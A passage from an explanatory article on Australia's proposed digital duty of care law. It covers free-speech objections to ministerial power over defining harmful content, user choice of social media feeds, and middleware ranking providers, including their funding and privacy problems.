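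Objections to letting regulators choose are strongest where politicians decide which content is harmful. ABC News reports that Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the new law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028. The American ambassador warned that vague definitions and heavy fines would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* objects that the draft gave the communications minister too much power.

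The government replies that it is "giving people control". That is a good answer on the feed choice, because someone who opts out of recommendations removes nobody's post and can change their mind, but it doesn't answer the objection to the rest of the law. The September draft let the minister add new kinds of harmful material after taking the regulator's advice, and the government's department acknowledged that services might respond with stricter moderation than intended. UTS argues that duties aimed at a platform's systems raise fewer free-speech problems than duties to remove content, but that the draft's long lists of harmful material would push companies back towards removal.

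Letting users choose their feed avoids most of these objections. Wells argues in a Department of Infrastructure transcript that the feed should be "their choice, not big tech’s choice". But a choice between the company's ranking and posts from followed accounts still gives users no feed that favours accurate or important posts. Few people use more detailed controls, and one person's choice of feed also affects others.

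In an arrangement often called middleware, a platform would host the posts while newspapers, universities or companies supplied competing rankings. Bluesky already works this way, and the browser extensions in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge showed that outsiders can reorder other sites' feeds on a computer. People would need to trust a provider instead of writing their own formula, and could leave if it served them badly.

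Such providers would still need money, and one that sold advertising would have the same reason as the platforms to favour engagement. To personalise well, they would also need data about what people read. This raises a privacy problem, particularly when posts come from friends who never agreed to share them with another company. None of the laws described here requires a platform to let outside providers rank its main feed.
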